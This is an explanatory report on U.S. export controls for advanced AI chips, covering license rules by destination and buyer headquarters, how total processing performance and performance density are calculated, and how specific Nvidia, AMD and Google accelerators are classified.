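# U.S. export controls on high-performance chips: which accelerators, systems and workstation cards are covered, and where the thresholds lie

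## What do the U.S. chip controls cover, and how does a license requirement work?

The United States restricts foreign sales of the fastest computer chips for artificial intelligence, along with the cards, servers and supercomputers that contain them. A seller must get a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, before shipping such a chip to certain countries, or to certain companies wherever they are. BIS introduced the controls in October 2022, with China as their main target. It widened them in 2023 and rewrote parts of them in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

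### The agency, the regulations and the control list

BIS writes and applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the U.S. rules on exporting commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2026) that its authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also lets it put a rule into force without asking for comments first. Its chip rules of 2022, 2023 and November 2026 were all "interim final rules", which bind exporters before BIS has answered the public's comments. Comments on the November 2026 rule close on 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

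The EAR govern exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "transfers (in-country)", where goods pass to a new user or are put to a new use within a single foreign country. A chip therefore stays under U.S. rules after its first foreign buyer receives it.

Many of the chips are made outside the United States, but the EAR can still cover them under the foreign direct product rule, which BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* restated in January 2025. A foreign-made chip is covered if it meets both a product scope and a destination scope. The product scope broadly requires that U.S. technology, software or equipment went into making the chip. Morrison Foerster reports that the destination scope is still worldwide after November 2026.

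BIS keeps a catalog of sensitive products, the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which exporters use to find the controls that apply. In 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment and components, as opposed to software (D) or technology (E). Letters after the point mark classes within the entry, with 3A090.a covering the higher class of chips and 3A090.b the lower. Computers and assemblies that contain such chips have their own entry, 4A090.

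Some products were already listed elsewhere, for instance because they perform encryption. The 2022 rule covered these with a catch-all phrase for any other listed item that met the same performance limits. BIS (2023) replaced the phrase with explicit ".z" paragraphs in nine ECCNs, so an encryption product with a fast enough chip now falls under, say, 5A992.z. Exporters had complained about the 2022 rule's complexity. One told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it and that other companies would "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. BIS disagreed that so few people could understand the rule, but it simplified the text.

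### The hardware

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers developed this design for drawing images and later found that it suited AI well. An accelerator is a chip or card that handles heavy calculation in place of a server's general-purpose processor, such as Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU from 2022. A workstation card is a GPU board for the desktop computer of an engineer, film editor or scientist. A high-performance computing (HPC) system links many processors, usually across many servers, to work on one large problem such as a weather forecast.

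These categories overlap, and a manufacturer may use closely related chips in a gaming card and a data-center product. This is one reason BIS considers a chip's intended market as well as its speed.

### What the government wants to prevent

In 2023 BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's access to technology that would modernize its military. It argued that advanced chips and supercomputers help in developing weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that AI models trained on the chips can improve the design and use of all of these. The controls therefore target frontier AI as well as the military's own computers, on the theory that the military could use a strong commercial model.

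BIS's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), relies more on the theory and lists dangers including cyber-espionage, "weaponized disinformation" and more effective weapons. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, from its new limit on remote computing because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

In the November text, BIS follows Executive Order 14434 and writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where its earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an advanced AI chip, and the term does not indicate how intelligent any system is. The drafting was also unusual. BIS (2026) attributed the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in its press release, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes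 a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written itself.

### Four questions that news reports merge

Whether a particular sale can go ahead depends on four separate questions:

1. Does BIS classify the item as controlled?
2. Does the destination, or the location of the buyer's headquarters, create a license requirement?
3. If so, does a license exception remove the need to apply?
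4. If not, what policy will BIS follow when it reviews the application?

"Controlled" does not mean "banned". A controlled chip can go to a German company in Germany without a license under these rules, and some sales that do need a license have a good chance of getting one. The new limit in the November rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world if they supply enough computing to companies based in countries under U.S. arms embargoes. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the rule restricts data centers in those countries, which wrongly implies that a data center in Norway could not be covered.

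For example, a U.S. distributor might want to sell H100s to a Chinese internet company that plans to install half of them near Shanghai and half at a subsidiary in Frankfurt.

### Is the H100 a controlled item?

The H100 is controlled regardless of who buys it. BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing speed; by performance density, which is TPP relative to chip area; and by whether the maker designs or markets them for data centers. The H100 is a data-center chip with a TPP far above the threshold for 3A090.a. Installing it in a server changes the relevant entry to 4A090 or a .z paragraph, but it remains controlled.

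### Does this sale need a license?

BIS sorts countries into overlapping groups, three of which matter for chips. D:1 contains countries that raise national-security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a U.S. arms embargo. Johnson counts more than 20 countries in D:5, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. Hong Kong counts as part of China, but Macau does not, so BIS names it separately. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items expanded* says this is to prevent diversion to the mainland.

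The 2023 rule required a license for Macau and country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but exempted countries that also belong to groups A:5 or A:6, which contain close U.S. partners. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended the requirement for the higher class of chips worldwide. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce that rule, but eCFR's *Regional stability* still contained the worldwide license requirement in June 2026. The November rule formally removes it and, according to Morrison Foerster's reading, restores the earlier requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5.

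It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which in the government's view present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add further countries. In these five countries, buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt from the requirement, provided that the sales are reported. Stan describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster specifies that the party shipping or transferring the chips must file them. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without the license that a Malaysian competitor would need for the same hardware.

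| Where the H100 is going | Who is buying | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| D:1, D:4 or D:5 (outside A:5 and A:6), or Macau | Anyone | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Company with a U.S. headquarters or ultimate parent | No, subject to reporting |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Any other company | Yes |
| Anywhere else abroad | Company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Yes |
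| Anywhere else abroad | Any other company | No, unless a separate control applies |

The separate controls in the last row include the Entity List, on which BIS names particular companies and institutions, and the new limit on remote computing.

The Shanghai half of the order needs a license because of its destination. Germany is in none of the listed groups, but the sale to the Frankfurt subsidiary needs a license too, because of what practitioners often call the headquarters rule. Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a license to sell these chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips are shipped elsewhere. BIS's 2024 wording applied this rule to destinations outside D:1, D:4 and D:5, where the destination alone did not already trigger a license requirement. Without the rule, a Chinese company could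 use a foreign subsidiary to buy chips it could not import.

The AI Diffusion Rule moved the license requirement for the higher class of chips into a different section of the EAR, as part of its worldwide licensing scheme. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied all along. It added that, "until further notice", bona fide data-center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

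The headquarters rule depends on who owns the buyer, and a customer who rents chips is not a buyer. The rule would not have applied if the Chinese company had instead rented H100s from a German cloud provider. Since 2009, BIS had taken the position that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows what that position allows for large volumes.

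### Does a license exception apply?

A license exception lets a seller export a controlled item without applying for a license, if the seller meets set conditions. The EAR contain many exceptions, including for replacing faulty parts, but § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) limits which ones sellers may use for advanced chips. In a correction, BIS (2024) clarified that the limits also cover buyers with a parent company in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever those buyers are.

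Two license exceptions exist specifically for this hardware: Notified Advanced Computing, which BIS created in 2023, and Advanced Computing Authorized, which came later. Neither covers the H100, because both exclude data-center products that reach the 3A090.a limits. The November rule abolished several exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule but kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which is for companies that make chips, so an internet company stocking its data centers does not qualify. The distributor therefore has to apply for a license for both halves of the order.

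### How will BIS review the application?

The license review policy sets BIS's starting position on an application. BIS expects to grant a license under a presumption of approval unless it finds a problem, and to refuse one under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review carries neither presumption. In 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of approval for most destinations outside D:5 and Macau, and a presumption of denial for D:5, Macau and companies based there.

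On 15 January 2026 BIS eased its licensing policy for China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the seller ships it from the United States to a user located in China or Macau. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 as an example. The H100 also qualifies, since it has the same computing speed and slower memory. This policy is not among the four changes that BIS lists in its summary of the November rule.

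The Shanghai half of the order can therefore go forward, but with a good deal of paperwork. Under the text in the Federal Register, the distributor must certify that:

- the sale will not delay any U.S. customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for U.S. users;
- the total computing power of H100s sent to China and Macau will stay within half of what U.S. customers have received;
- the chips are not for military or intelligence use, and the buyer screens the people who log in to them remotely;
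- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the shipment before it leaves.

An application without the certification faces a presumption of denial. Even when the application is complete, approval is discretionary. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year because companies would be more likely to apply when denial is not the default.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China and Macau, and for chips that reach China from a third country instead of directly from the United States. So a Chinese company that orders the same chip for Shanghai and Frankfurt has a real chance of a license for Shanghai but almost none for Frankfurt. This is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of the controls, because the Chinese state could easily reach the machines in Shanghai, while those in Frankfurt would be on an ally's territory.

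## How is a chip's performance measured?

Anyone with the manufacturer's data sheet and the area of the silicon can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density without running the chip. The technical notes to entry 3A090 define both measures, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) includes those notes in full. The November 2026 rule seems not to have changed the definitions. Morrison Foerster lists no change to either formula, and the rule uses TPP for its new limit on remote computing.

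### Total processing performance

The legal formula is:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third: D = A × B + C. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which takes a very large number of these operations. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, for example, takes 64, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's first Tensor Cores, the matrix units it added to its GPUs in 2017, did all 64 in one clock cycle.

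The 2 is there because chipmakers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets give speed in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or TOPS (trillions of operations per second, usually on whole numbers), and both figures already include the 2. Someone working from a data sheet can therefore use a shorter formula:

**TPP = TFLOPS or TOPS × bit length**

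Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. It is 16 for the FP16 format and 8 for FP8 and INT8. If the two inputs have different lengths, the longer one counts. The length of the running total does not matter. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results in 32 bits to limit rounding errors, but their bit length is still 16.

In the notes' example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits.

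The 2022 rule multiplied bits by TOPS but never defined an "operation". Exporters complained that the industry had no consistent definition either, so two companies could have calculated figures for the same chip that differed by a factor of two. BIS considered publishing a guide to the calculation but instead rewrote the text in 2023, with help from its technical advisory committee.

### The H100 worked in full

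The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 is the SXM module, which mounts directly on a server's circuit board. It has 528 Tensor Cores, each of which can do 1,024 FP8 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, and it runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second.

1. 528 × 1,024 × 1.83 billion is about 989.4 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so MacTOPS is 989.4.
2. Doubling this gives about 1,979 TFLOPS, which is Nvidia's rating for FP8.
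3. 1,979 × 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832.

The plug-in PCIe version of the H100 has fewer active cores and a lower clock speed. Nvidia rates it at about 1,513 TFLOPS in FP8, for a TPP of 12,104. An exporter therefore has to look up the exact version of the product.

This is a theoretical peak, which assumes that every Tensor Core does useful work in every cycle at top speed. The notes ask for the maximum "theoretically possible" and assume that it equals the highest figure in the manufacturer's own literature. (The regulation refers to the maker's "annual or brochure", presumably meaning "manual".)

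### Dense and sparse rates

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 SXM lists 3,958 TFLOPS for FP8, with a footnote that this is the rate "with sparsity". The rate without sparsity is 1,979 TFLOPS.

A sparse matrix has many values that are zero. Since 2020, Nvidia's Tensor Cores have been able to skip some of the unnecessary multiplications by zero. As Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, this requires at least two of every four neighboring values to be zero. The chip then skips half the multiplications, and Nvidia doubles the performance rating. Most data does not follow this pattern unless developers prune a model to fit it.

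BIS counts only the dense rate, which assumes the chip doesn't skip calculations involving zeros. If a data sheet gives only the sparse rate, as the H100's does, the exporter has to halve that figure before using it.

### Chips that handle several number formats

Most AI chips can calculate in several formats, and the format with the highest TPP determines the chip's classification. The table uses dense rates from Nvidia's specifications. The rates for the B200 and B300, two data-center GPUs from Nvidia's more recent Blackwell generation, are rounded.

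| Chip | Bit length | TFLOPS or TOPS | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| A100 | 8 | 624 | 4,992 |
| H100 SXM | 16 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| H100 SXM | 8 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| B200 | 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| B200 | 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 4 | 15,000 | 60,000 |

On the A100, Nvidia's main data-center GPU before the H100, halving the length of the numbers exactly doubles the speed, so the two formats give the same TPP. The same is true of the H100 and B200. A manufacturer therefore cannot raise a chip's TPP just by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a popular estimate of how fast GPUs improve, for comparing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. The resulting rate of progress is nearly double their own estimate.

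The B300 is an exception, since it is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. A multiplier circuit shrinks faster than the numbers it multiplies, so a designer can fit more than twice as many 4-bit multipliers as 8-bit ones in the same space. The B300's TPP is therefore 50 percent higher than the B200's, although the two chips are equally fast at 8 bits. Four-bit numbers are well suited to running a finished model, but training with them is harder because the rounding errors are larger. For a developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits, the B300's TPP overstates its advantage over the B200.

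### Adding up processors and dies

TPP covers all the processing units on a chip. A GPU's data sheet normally gives the combined speed of all its Tensor Cores, so the exporter doesn't need to add them up. But the manufacturer of a laptop chip with a graphics processor and a separate neural-network engine may rate the two separately, in which case the exporter would calculate a TPP for each and add them.

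The notes do not define "processing unit", so their wording could support counting a GPU's ordinary cores as well as its Tensor Cores. The usual TPP figure for the H100, 15,832, counts only the Tensor Cores. Its ordinary cores can also do multiply-accumulates, and including them would add about 2,100 but would not change the chip's classification. Nvidia evidently left out the ordinary cores when it designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The H20's Tensor Cores alone give a TPP of 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400, and including its ordinary cores would have put it over that limit.

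Some chips combine several dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, in one package. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Nvidia did this with Blackwell because its single dies were approaching the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print. The notes do not discuss such packages separately, but the control list's examples of integrated circuits include multichip ones, so the dies in a package count together. Nvidia's ratings for the B200 and B300 already cover both dies.

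For 3A090, TPP is added up only within a single package. In 2023 BIS explained that 3A090 measures a single chip, unlike Adjusted Peak Performance, an older measure for computers, which combines many. Two separately packaged GPUs on one card therefore each have their own TPP. BIS does add up TPP across chips for some other purposes, such as the November 2026 limit on remote computing, which is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s.

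### Performance density

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area**

Applicable die area is the total area, in square millimeters, of the logic dies that have a "non-planar transistor architecture". In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel beneath the gate, which switches the current on and off. In a non-planar transistor, such as a FinFET, the channel stands up from the surface and the gate wraps around it. Chipmakers generally switched to FinFETs at the generation they call 16 or 14 nanometers, so nearly all modern AI processors use non-planar transistors.

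The whole area of a qualifying die counts, including its caches and any disabled cores, such as the roughly one-twelfth of cores that Nvidia disables on the H100 SXM's die. Memory chips in the same package do not count because they are not logic dies.

The H100's die measures about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The PCIe version has the same die but a lower TPP, so its density is about 14.9. The A100's die is slightly larger, at 826 square millimeters, and its density is about 6.0. Current equipment can print a die of at most 858 square millimeters, so the B300's two dies cannot exceed 1,716 together, and its density must be at least about 35.

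Density does not depend on chip size. If Nvidia cut an H100 into two equal chips, each would have half the TPP and half the area, so its density would still be 19.4. BIS added the measure in 2023 to stop buyers from using many smaller chips to get around the TPP limit.

The definition of applicable die area is unclear in two cases. A chip made entirely with planar transistors has an applicable die area of zero, and the notes do not explain how to calculate its performance density. This rarely matters, since few chips that old are fast enough to come near the limits. The second case is HBM4, the latest generation of the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors. Its bottom layer is a logic die, which some manufacturers make with FinFETs, a type of non-planar transistor. This layer takes up about as much area as the whole stack, so if it counts as applicable die area, a chip's performance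 density could fall sharply when it switches to HBM4.

A foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design, may know a die's area but not how fast the design will run. BIS tells foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless they have specified evidence that it does not. Such evidence includes a statement of the chip's TPP and performance density from a designer that BIS has approved or authorized, or a transistor count below 30 billion (the H100 has 80 billion). The foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimeter. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

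### Common errors

The sparse rate is easy to use by mistake because it is often the one on the data sheet. For the H100, this gives 3,958 × 8 = 31,664, twice the correct TPP. Another mistake is to use the data-sheet TFLOPS in place of MacTOPS in the legal formula, which counts the factor of 2 twice. This gives 2 × 1,979 × 8, which is also 31,664, so two people who make different mistakes can get the same wrong figure.

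Either mistake could change how BIS treats a sale. At 31,664, the H100 would appear to exceed the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review of sales to China, and so face a presumption of denial. Understating the figure is riskier for the exporter. Halving a rate that is already dense would give 7,916 for the H100, and the same mistake with a slower chip could lead the exporter to miss a license requirement.

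Errors in calculating performance density usually come from using the wrong silicon area. Adding 600 square millimeters for the H100's memory would lower its density from 19.4 to 11.2. Dividing a two-die chip's TPP by the area of only one die would double the result.

### What the two numbers leave out

Neither number includes memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP and density, despite the H200's larger and faster memory. Memory matters because a processor does no work while it waits for data, and memory is improving more slowly than computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. Over ten years, those rates would multiply computing speed by almost 130 and memory by only about 8.

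The measure also doesn't include the speed of the links between chips, even though training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The 2022 version of 3A090 included a minimum link speed, called the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", but BIS dropped it in 2023. In the document that made this change, BIS wrote in a reply to comments that the revised entry "retains this parameter", but the entry contains no such limit.

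The speed a user gets also depends heavily on the software and the workload. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, it reported using 38 to 43 percent of their theoretical 16-bit peak. A chip with the same TPP and poorer software might do much worse. BIS still has good reason to use the peak, because an exporter can calculate it before a sale and it doesn't depend on what the buyer does. Achieved speed varies with the task and improves as programmers learn to use the chip.

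A more serious gap, given the government's stated aims, is high-precision arithmetic. Many scientific simulations, including those for weapons design, traditionally use 64-bit numbers. A chip's 64-bit speed usually has no effect on its classification, because only the format with the highest TPP counts. The H100 can do about 67 TFLOPS at 64 bits, and the B300 only a little over 1, because Nvidia gave up most of that capability in favor of AI. The B300 would therefore be far slower than the H100 in a traditional 64-bit simulation, even though its TPP is almost four times as high.

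## Which data-center accelerators are captured?

Entry 3A090 divides processors into two classes. A data-center chip belongs to the higher class, 3A090.a, if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

It belongs to the lower class, 3A090.b, if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or
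- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

The two classes date from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS printed these numbers when it corrected the entry in February 2025, and they appear to be still in force, since neither its summary of the November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes mentions a new limit.

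Besides GPUs, a note to the entry lists tensor processing units, vision and text processors, in-memory processors, programmable logic chips and chips built for a single application. A chip not designed or marketed for data centers is covered only if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more. A third class, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory.

### The limits as a map

The limits are easier to follow on a map with TPP running from left to right and density from bottom to top:

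| Density | TPP below 1,600 | TPP 1,600 to below 2,400 | TPP 2,400 to below 4,800 | TPP 4,800 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.92 or more | Outside | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |
| 3.2 to below 5.92 | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 1.6 to below 3.2 | Outside | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| Below 1.6 | Outside | Outside | Outside | 3A090.a |

The performance-density threshold for control falls in steps as a chip's total processing performance rises. Chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more are controlled at any density.

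The two classes overlap in the legal text, though not on the map, because the second test for 3A090.b has no upper limit on TPP. AMD's MI250X, a data-center GPU from 2021, has a TPP of about 6,130 and a density of about 4.2, so it meets both definitions. BIS must intend the higher class to take precedence, since the 4,800 limit would otherwise have little effect on chips of medium density.

Each density limit also implies a minimum area of silicon. To get below a density of 1.6, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs more than 1,500 square millimeters, far above the 858-square-millimeter limit for a single die. A modern single-die data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more is therefore always controlled. Only packages that combine several large dies can fall in the "outside" cell at the bottom of the third TPP column.

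A chip can stay outside both classes more easily with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 than with a higher one. At 1,600 it needs more than 500 square millimeters of logic, and just under 2,400 it needs about 750, both of which fit on one die. Nvidia's H20 is in this range and falls outside both classes with a density of 2.9, although BIS later required a license for it because of its memory.

### Classifying particular chips

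The TPP figures below use the manufacturers' dense rates. Nvidia does not publish the area of the B200's two dies, so the table gives the largest area they could have. The area for AMD's MI325X is a third-party estimate, and Google says only that its TPU v4 die is smaller than 600 square millimeters.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | at most 1,716 | at least 23.3 | 3A090.a |
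| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | about 2,400 | about 8.7 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100 SXM and H200 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia L40S | 5,864 | 608.5 | 9.64 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | under 600 | over 7.3 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 608.5 | 4.76 | 3A090.b |
| Nvidia L4 | 1,940 | 294.5 | 6.59 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia L20 | 1,912 | 608.5 | 3.14 | Outside |
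| Nvidia T4 | 1,040 | 545 | 1.91 | Outside |

TPP alone determines the class of every chip from the A100 upward, so the doubt about the area of the B200 and MI325X does not affect how they are classified. The MI325X is still a useful example of how to count area. AMD stacks eight compute dies on four larger dies that hold cache and connections, and all twelve count because all twelve use FinFETs. Counting only the compute dies would overstate the density, at about 23.

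The MI325X's TPP is less than half a percent below the limit for case-by-case review of sales to China, and BIS named it as an example of a chip that qualifies.

The TPU v4 is the only entry that is not a GPU. Google designed it for machine learning and rents out time on it in its own data centers, but shipping one to a data center abroad is still an export. Although its TPP is below 4,800, its performance density puts it in the higher class.

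The L40S, L40 and L20 all use the same die, but Nvidia gives them different speeds by disabling cores or limiting how fast they work. As a result, the L40S falls in the higher class of 3A090, the L40 falls in the lower class, and the L20 falls outside 3A090.

### The L4

The L4 is the strangest result in the table. Nvidia introduced this small card in 2023 for running trained AI models and processing video. It draws 72 watts, about a tenth as much as an H100, and has 24 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory. Nvidia's data sheet rates it at 485 TFLOPS in FP8, with sparsity.

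1. Halving 485 gives a dense rate of 242.5 TFLOPS.
2. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 1,940.
3. Dividing by the die area of 294.5 square millimeters gives a density of 6.59.

With a TPP of 1,940, the L4 is about an eighth as fast as the H100. But its performance density exceeds 5.92, so it falls in the top class, 3A090.a, along with the B200, which has about 20 times its TPP. The L4 also has a higher performance density than the A100, a far more powerful chip, mainly because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures both, makes the L4 on a newer process that fits more transistors into each square millimeter. The L4's predecessor, the T4, which Nvidia sold from 2018 for the same kind of work, is outside 3A090 because it is slower.

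Nvidia could have moved the L4 to a different class by enlarging its die or lowering its TPP. At the same TPP, a die larger than about 328 square millimeters would put it in 3A090.b, and one larger than about 606 square millimeters would take it out of 3A090. With the same die, a TPP below about 1,743 would put it in 3A090.b, and one below 1,600 would take it out of 3A090.

The L20 roughly matches the first option. It has almost the same TPP as the L4 but spreads it over a die twice the size, so it falls into neither class. It also has twice the memory, with nearly three times the bandwidth (864 gigabytes per second against 300). Memory speed often limits how fast a large language model runs, so someone running one would generally prefer the uncontrolled L20.

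The L40 has about 50 percent more TPP than the L4, but it is in the lower class, so it may qualify for license exceptions that exclude the L4.

The L4 supports the concern of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about buyers who combine many small chips. Eight L4s have a total TPP of 15,520, about the same as one H100, and draw less power. However, they would be a poor substitute for training a large model, because L4s exchange data through ordinary server slots at up to 64 gigabytes per second, while H100s have dedicated links that carry 900. Eight L4s come much closer to an H100 for running smaller models, where each card can work alone. The L4's weakness in training doesn't fit well with BIS's justification for its 2023 changes, which was that some uncontrolled chips offered nearly the same capability for training as controlled ones.

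### What happens to chips below the limits?

A chip that 3A090 does not cover usually falls under 3A991.p, a class with much lighter controls. BIS originally wrote 3A991.p for chips that no other entry specifies and that have a processing performance of 8 TOPS or more, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). BIS adjusted the entry in 2023 to match the new version of 3A090.

Eight TOPS is very little for a modern processor. Many phone chips exceed it, the T4 reaches 130 TOPS, and the L20 reaches about 239. Entry 3A991 carries only anti-terrorism controls, which by themselves require a license for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. A distributor can therefore normally sell an L20 to an online retailer in China without a license, but would need one if, for example, the buyer were on the Entity List or another rule restricted the buyer's intended use.

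### When the manufacturer cannot confirm the performance

All of these classifications rely on figures from the chip's designer. If the designer lies, the foundry that makes the chip may not find out. It can learn little from the die alone, as the three Nvidia cards that share one show. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that a contract might forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

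Huawei exploited this weakness to obtain dies from TSMC, even though the United States had barred such sales since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. According to a letter to BIS from the House Select Committee on China (2026), the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. The committee estimates that Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024 and reports that TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion.

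In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits. The L4, for example, exceeds them with 35.8 billion. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have another company package them into a more powerful chip.

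In January 2025 BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centers. The second presumption stops a foundry from relying on the lighter treatment of chips that are not for data centers. A chip is "advanced" if it is made with a 16/14-nanometer or newer process, or with non-planar transistors. This definition includes the main processors of most current phones.

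The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers. A distributor selling finished L20 cards still classifies them from the data sheet.

### Three ways to rebut the presumption

A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption with one of three kinds of evidence:

- **The designer's figures.** An "approved" or "authorized" designer states the chip's TPP and density, and they are below the 3A090.a limits.
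- **The foundry's transistor count.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **The packager's transistor count.** A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

BIS started with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. Others can apply to a committee of several U.S. agencies, which considers factors such as the applicant's ownership, its record of obeying export rules and whether it has long bought advanced chips. Companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or with a parent there, cannot apply.

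An authorized designer is one that BIS has not yet vetted but that is headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries. It must have no presence in Macau or a D:5 country, and no parent based there. It must also give information about itself and its chips to the foundry, which reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry must complete a questionnaire that covers warning signs, such as a customer who overpays or lists a freight forwarder as the final destination.

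BIS meant this status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval and would have lost its authorized status 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026, partly to give BIS more time to process applications.

The other two kinds of evidence don't require trusting the designer. But an estimate based on die size tends to be too high, because it assumes the designer packed the die as tightly as the process allows. In a close case, the foundry may count transistors with software that reads the chip's layout file. If the package contains several dies, their transistor counts are added together.

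For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit is due to rise to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in February 2025 has no figure for 2028, so, read literally, it would return the limit to 30 billion that year. A more serious mistake comes a few lines later, where one paragraph tells foundries to presume that chips *below* the transistor limits are in 3A090.a, the reverse of the test. BIS's explanation of the rule uses "exceeding", so this is clearly a drafting error.

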